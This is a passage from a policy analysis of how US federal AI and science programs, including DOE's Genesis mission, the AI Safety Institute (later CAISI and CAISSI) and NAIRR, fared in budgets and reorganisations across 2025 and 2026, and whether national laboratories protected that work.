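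Genesis probably isn't the reason for the cuts in the 2027 budget request, because the administration had asked for very similar ones in 2025, months before it created the mission. The earlier figures below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, and the later ones from Zhang.

| Office of Science program | Cut requested for 2026, before Genesis | Cut requested for 2027 |
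|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | 55 percent | 54 percent |
| Basic energy sciences (mainly materials and chemistry) | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| High energy physics | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| Nuclear physics | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| Fusion | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Computing | 2 percent | 1 percent |

Only basic energy sciences would have fared much worse in the second request. Trump's officials evidently wanted a smaller Office of Science with or without Genesis.

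Biological and environmental research would take the deepest cut, losing more than half its budget. The White House gave a different reason for this cut, saying it was eliminating "climate change and Green New Scam research". DOE would close a facility that measures how clouds and the atmosphere affect sunlight and heat. Genesis had more influence on what would be kept than on what would be cut, since most of the remaining environmental modeling would focus on AI and Genesis.

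The request would cut research funding more deeply than the program totals show. Nuclear physics would lose 9 percent overall, but its research funding would fall 30 percent, from $210 million to $148 million. High energy physics research would fall 34 percent, from $431 million to $284 million. Even the computing program, which is central to Genesis, would spend less on mathematics and computer science research and more on machines and AI projects.

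Outside DOE, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That one-year cut of about $4.8 billion is almost as large as the whole federal commitment to Genesis announced that July. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about making them alongside such a cut. The foundation had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI, and he did not think Genesis could replace it.

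These cuts were requests, and Congress has shown little interest in the deepest ones. The House would give biological and environmental research $800 million, about twice what the administration wanted, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). That would still be $54 million less than in 2026. The damage that nuclear physicists described in March 2026 came instead from how DOE divided a budget that Congress had already passed.

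### Gil's reply

In his November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He usually argues that the mission has used its money well and needs more from Congress. He told Wilkinson that month that a lack of money was keeping Genesis from having the effect it should. He pointed to partnerships as one way to stretch the budget, but did not think they could replace support from Congress. He called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He said he had spent months giving members of both parties details, demonstrations and technical help.

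Whether his denial is right depends on what "diverting" means. If it means spending money against Congress's instructions, there is no public evidence that he did so. Congress funds broad programs, and DOE has considerable freedom within them, so it can spend nuclear physics money on AI for nuclear physics. But if it means using money for Genesis that would otherwise have gone to ordinary research grants, DOE very likely did so, judging by its description of the 2026 competition.

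His appeal to Congress is also hard to reconcile with the administration's budget request. In June he told Axios that lawmakers had to appropriate more for scientific research, two months after the administration asked them to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. Officials are expected to defend the president's request in public, so he may have argued against the cuts in private.

Gil and the nuclear physicists want much the same thing from Congress, which is separate money for Genesis. That would make his program more secure and let them see how much it cost and whether their grants were paying for it. The Senate's $467.8 million ceiling would partly achieve this if it survives the final negotiations and Congress adds the money to the research budget instead of taking it from that budget.

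## Did housing the AI work in laboratories help it survive?

AI work at the national laboratories mostly survived the change of president, but it might have done just as well anywhere else in the government. If the laboratories protected it, AI programs elsewhere should have fared worse after January 2025, and laboratory research on subjects Trump disliked should have held up fairly well.

Two AI programs outside the laboratories serve as comparisons. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), at the Commerce Department, tests AI models and has been renamed twice. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. Renewable energy research at the laboratory in Colorado provides a comparison within the laboratory system.

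### The AI Safety Institute loses its leaders and its name

The Commerce Department created AISI in November 2023 at Biden's direction and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No statute required AISI to exist. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, neither organization had a permanent leader.

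That same month NIST prepared to cut 497 people. According to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025), the list included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a program to support the US chip industry. Axios expected the cuts to leave AISI "gutted". These were plans described by unnamed sources. The institute kept working, and in February it signed a new research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

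By May the administration had decided to rename the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement would have given it that name and largely the same responsibilities. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But he also wanted the center to keep checking that commercial AI met national security standards, which was much of its old job.

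For the next year, CAISI seemed to have kept its function despite its new name. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The institute had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden, as MeriTalk noted when NSM-25 came out.

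Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

### CAISI stops publishing

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's new order on cyber testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the pause to a White House dispute over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

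One objection came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. In a letter of June 30, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His main argument was about competition with China. CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he thought American businesses needed such warnings.

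The pause seems to have lasted. In November, the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found that the center had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the center more attention and money.

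Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

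By then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change reveals little about the center itself, because Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA staff hurrying to change the agency's communications and computer systems to match.

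Some publication continued. In October Scale AI released DualChem, the first test to come out of the February 2025 agreement. It has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to make a particular substance. The roughly 30 models Scale tested typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

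The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem. NSM-25 had told the Energy Department to prepare for classified tests of chemical risks, but there is still no public sign of those preparations. So the clearest public result on AI and chemical dangers since 2024 came from an office outside the laboratories and a private company, although DualChem is a different and less sensitive kind of test than the classified ones.

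On November 24 the center also asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. The center can evidently still publish testing methods, which are useful but do not replace reports on how particular models performed. Its findings on individual models stay mostly private.

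The center's funding is another weakness. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and its British counterpart has about eight times as much. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure.

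### The research program that kept its name

NAIRR survived much more easily. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, after Biden's 2023 executive order called for one, and NSM-25 also endorsed it. Many university researchers can't afford the computers they need to study AI, so the program gives them computing time, data and models from agencies and companies. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day and rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, but neither decision ended the pilot.

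According to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026), the National AI Research Resource pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF decided to make it permanent instead. In September 2025, eight months into Trump's term, NSF invited proposals for a center to run it. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Both centers belong to public universities.

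The NAIRR award is $35 million over five years. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, explains that it pays for a single website where researchers can find and request resources, along with training, technical help and coordination. The program's partners have to provide most of the computing, so NAIRR's future depends on their willingness to contribute as well as on NSF.

The pilot also had satisfied users before anyone had to decide whether to keep it, so closing it would have annoyed many people and saved very little money. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, by NSF's count, and attracted over 25 nongovernment partners. Bruch puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June to write the program into law.

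NAIRR survived at NSF even though the administration wanted to shrink the agency drastically. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the 2027 budget would cut NSF's funding by 54 percent, repeating proposals that Congress had rejected the year before. Yet the administration was willing to protect AI. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets aside $655 million for it, about a sixth of the agency's proposed regular budget, and lists AI and quantum science as the two "Frontier Initiatives" of highest strategic importance.

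### Renewable energy inside a laboratory

DOE renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025. If housing research in a national laboratory protected it from politics, the lab's work on solar and wind power should have been fairly safe.

The changes went beyond the laboratory's name. Officials said its mission had changed, the department broke up several of its clean-energy offices, and none of the 26 Genesis challenges is mainly about solar, wind or hydrogen. The laboratory's work on the electric grid fared better. Slides that the Department of Energy (2026) presented in March list one of its systems, a virtual environment for studying how different energy sources work together, among the resources for Genesis. The president wanted the grid work but not the clean-energy work, and being housed in the same laboratory did not protect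 them equally.

A new name and a list of equipment don't show how many solar researchers kept their jobs or budgets, so this is only a partial test. Biological and environmental research, the Office of Science program that covers climate, is a firmer test because its budget is easy to follow. It pays for work at laboratories and universities. The administration asked Congress to cut the program's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress raised it slightly, from $851 million to $854 million, according to CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). The administration then asked for $396 million for 2027.

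That is a cut of 54 percent, which happens to match the one for NSF. A science program with strong ties to the laboratories and a science agency outside the Energy Department faced equally deep cuts, and in 2026 Congress refused the deepest cuts to both.

### Scoring the three cases

The table covers the period from January 2025 to November 2026.

| Strand | AI Safety Institute | NAIRR | Renewable energy research at the Colorado laboratory |
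|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Weakened. Biden's instructions are gone and no statute has replaced them | Weakened on paper. NSF continues it under its general powers | Weakened. The laboratory remains, but officials redefined its mission |
| Money | Survived at a low level, up to $10 million a year | Survived, with $35 million over five years for operations | Uncertain |
| People and machines | Badly disrupted, with repeated changes of leader | Survived, with a long-term operator | Uncertain for staff, though a grid system joined Genesis |
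| Function | Testing survived, but public reports on models mostly stopped | Survived and became permanent | Grid research survived, while solar and wind lost priority |
| Name | Changed twice | Kept | Changed |

NAIRR has the best record of the three and is not in a laboratory. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that AI work needed a laboratory to survive.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because these programs do very different jobs. It is fairer to compare each laboratory program with the most similar program outside the laboratories.

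The program most similar to AISI, now CAISI, is the NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge. Both test companies' models for dangerous knowledge, and both worked with Anthropic. The NNSA's work seems to have faced less disruption over the two years. Its nonproliferation office asked Congress in two successive budgets, in almost the same words, to fund the experts, while CAISI's staff faced cuts, new leaders and an order to stop publishing. But secrecy may account for much of the difference. CAISI published reports that could embarrass a company or contradict an official. The NNSA had never published its results, so an order to stop publishing would not have affected it. The public might also never hear about disruption at the NNSA, such as the loss of three experts to the White House.

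In shared scientific computing, the program outside the laboratories was the one that survived. FASST and NAIRR both aimed to give scientists better access to data, computers and AI models. FASST disappeared despite the backing of 17 laboratories, while NAIRR, with only a small pilot at a science agency, kept everything, including its name. The most likely reason is that NAIRR already had users and partners by the time Biden left office, while FASST was still only a roadmap.

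### What might a laboratory protect, and from whom?

Laboratories have five features that could plausibly protect an AI program, and each has left some evidence.

Laboratory staff who work for contractors are protected from a purge of the federal workforce, but not from a loss of funding, because a contractor can lay people off too. The cuts that NIST planned in February 2025 were possible because its staff are federal employees. A president cannot dismiss an Argonne scientist in the same way. Rick Stevens, who helped design FASST under Biden and leads the ModCon consortium under Trump, worked for Argonne's contractor throughout. This protection isn't unique to laboratories, since the people who will run NAIRR work for universities in California and Texas. And two of the officials who carried AI work across the transition, Hal Finkel and Benjamin Brown, are federal employees who stayed.

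The supercomputers DOE already had made it easier for Trump to start Genesis, since his order could call for a demonstration within 270 days using existing equipment. DOE's March 2026 slides chart its main computers through 2033, including a planned sixth year of operations for Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and an extended period for Perlmutter, at Berkeley. But Frontier will run a climate model or an AI agent equally well. Owning it therefore protects a laboratory's ability to do AI research but not any particular program, and it did not protect FASST.

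**Secure facilities** are the most convincing of the five reasons, at least for nuclear risk. The tests depend on nuclear secrets and on experts cleared to see them, so a president who wants the tests done has almost nowhere else to send them. But this protection is narrow. When Trump ordered classified tests of cyber risks in June 2026, he had an alternative, the NSA, and put it in charge. He could also decide that he did not want nuclear tests at all, and the laboratories would then use the secure rooms for other work.

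Members of Congress defend laboratories in their own states, which probably helps the laboratories' overall budgets. Any effect on AI is harder to see. The Senate bill for FASST attracted one cosponsor and did not pass. After a year, Genesis still had no statute or budget line of its own, and both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office. The House committee voted unanimously for CAISI and NAIRR, although no laboratory was at stake. Budd, who defended CAISI's right to publish, and the House committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, both come from states with no national laboratory.

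Texas will help run NAIRR, so the universities may have home-state support of their own, but that support could hardly have decided a vote of 29 to 0.

Some laboratory work can be described in either party's language. Scientists can present the same model of the electric grid as part of the "energy transition" to one president and "energy dominance" to the next. This flexibility probably helped the projects that moved into Genesis. NAIRR's supporters also adapted their language. Bruch quotes the operations center's deputy director as saying that it aligns with Genesis, a program that did not exist when the pilot began. AISI had "safety" in its title and had to drop the word. Solar power is harder to redescribe for a president who dislikes it.

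Flexible language helps any scientist who depends on public money, so that advantage isn't unique to laboratories. Of the features listed, only the ability to test AI with nuclear secrets would be hard for anyone outside the Energy Department to copy.

### Orders against a supplier

The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 exposed a different weakness. By then the laboratories relied on companies for many of the AI models they used, so they could lose access to those models even if they owned their buildings, data and supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore's whole staff had access to Claude, for example, and Anthropic was a Genesis partner.

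The Pentagon's declaration that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and NSPM-11's instruction to end contracts with certain companies, told government customers to stop buying. A directive in June applied to the company itself. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the administration had forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model over security concerns, a shutdown that ended on July 1. When a company turns off a model for its customers, a Livermore scientist who uses it over the internet loses access just as a scientist at a bank would, regardless of her employment contract or security clearance.

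An older version of Claude, or a copy on the government's own machines, would be a separate matter. So would the NNSA's joint work with Anthropic, because testing a model for nuclear knowledge is different from buying it for office use, and NSPM-11 allows exceptions for testing. The orders do not settle whether Livermore's staff kept their access or whether the NNSA's experts kept working with the company. The answers would be valuable evidence because this is one of the few cases in which the White House opposed something the laboratories were already doing with AI. If Livermore had to give up Claude while the NNSA went on testing it, that would suggest that rare expertise, rather than being in a laboratory, protects a program.

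### Four other reasons the work might have survived

The simplest alternative explanation is that both parties wanted the AI work. The committee votes on CAISI and NAIRR are good evidence of this, as is DOE's AI research statute, which Congress passed in Trump's first term. But this shared support did not produce agreement on funding. The committee put off deciding how much CAISI needed, much as the Senate had dropped the figures from its FASST bill. The parties also disagreed about AI safety, where names and leadership changed most. Bipartisan support explains why AI work continued in general, but not why the transition was smooth for NAIRR and rough for AISI.

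Rivalry with China gave officials who disagreed on most other issues a reason to support AI. Budd used it to defend CAISI's public reports, and the White House used it to justify fewer restrictions on companies. Because the same argument was used to support both testing and deregulation, it can't be used to predict which programs will survive, but it helps explain why cutting AI research was never popular in either party.

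**Companies also had an interest** in keeping the programs going. The partner commitments that the Department of Energy announced in July 2026 included services and some direct funding, and the companies gain access to scientists, data and possible customers. More than 25 outside partners joined NAIRR, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Because companies backed programs both inside and outside the laboratories, their support can't explain differences between the two. That support may best explain the change from FASST's plan for government-owned machines to Genesis's reliance on partners.

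The president's own choices explain the most. Trump signed the Genesis order and set deadlines for the mission, which the White House now says it leads. His officials moved CAISI's staff closer to the White House and stopped its reports. They kept AI near the top of NSF's budget while proposing to halve the rest, and they saw no value in climate research, whether or not it was done in a laboratory. In nearly every case, the administration's view of a program's subject predicted its fate better than where the program was housed.

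NAIRR is a slight exception, because there is little sign that Trump took a personal interest in it. Career staff at NSF may have carried it forward because it fitted the president's priorities and nobody objected. Congress is a larger exception. Against the administration's wishes, it saved most of the environmental research budget and most of NSF in 2026, protecting work both inside and outside the Energy Department.

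The four explanations overlap a great deal. Trump's interest in AI is partly due to China and the companies, and members of both parties listen to the same companies. It would therefore be unwise to credit each explanation separately.

### Did the laboratories decide who got the work?

A more modest claim is that AI for science would have continued under Trump anyway, and that the laboratories influenced which agency received it. Trump chose the Energy Department in 2025, although other agencies could have run such a program. NSF had NAIRR, the Pentagon had far more money, and NIST had experience with AI standards.

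Sokhansanj and Arnold thought the Genesis order drew on DOE's strengths, which they listed as its laboratories, supercomputers and wide range of science. They also noted that the original order required specific actions only from DOE. According to the American Institute of Physics, Babin credited the 2025 budget law, which included AI money for DOE and the NNSA, with "helping to kickstart Genesis". Only laboratories could compete to build the Science Cloud and ModCon. An agency without its own supercomputers, data and instruments would have struggled to promise a working system in nine months.

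The evidence is weaker for the research projects. Laboratories lead 31 percent of the projects that DOE chose in July 2026, while universities lead 60 percent. These are shares of projects rather than dollars, and many university projects have laboratory partners. Still, if being a laboratory had determined who received the work, laboratories would probably lead more than a third of the projects.

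Other agencies now have a share of the work. NSF committed $380 million in July to establish 20 autonomous laboratories that use AI, according to GovCon Wire, more than DOE put into its own awards that day. NIST joined in August through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, rather than through CAISI, the part of NIST best known for AI (NIST, 2026). A week earlier, NIST had introduced a separate program that grades AI models using its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST was still expanding its AI work while CAISI, its testing center, struggled, which is another reason to doubt that the choice of agency mattered more than the type of work.

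The laboratories probably helped DOE win the leading role and the job of building the Platform. Their advantage was greatest at the beginning, when speed mattered and only existing equipment was available. It has shrunk as the mission has spread to universities, companies and other agencies.

### How much can one transition prove?

The evidence comes from one change of president and about half a dozen programs, which is very little evidence for a general rule about institutions. The programs also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of housing them in laboratories. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was young, small, run by federal employees and associated with AI safety, and any of these could explain its troubles. NAIRR was popular, cheap and already working. It is impossible to know whether AISI would have fared differently at Livermore.

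The same president, budget office and Congress also made decisions about all six programs, so together they provide less information than six independent cases would. The sample also includes only programs that people wrote about. A laboratory might have quietly closed a small AI project in the spring of 2025 without leaving a public record, and missing such closures would make AI work in laboratories look more secure than it is.

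The handover from Trump to Biden in 2021 provides a little more evidence. Laboratory scientists held their first AI workshops in 2019 and their second round in 2022, and the planning continued despite the change of party. The laboratories may have protected this long-term work, but it is also possible that neither president had any reason to interfere.

These explanations can't yet be separated, because no president has tried to shrink AI research at the laboratories. Biden and Trump disagreed about what AI was for and how carefully to control it, but both wanted the laboratories to do more with it, so nobody knows whether the laboratories could resist cuts.
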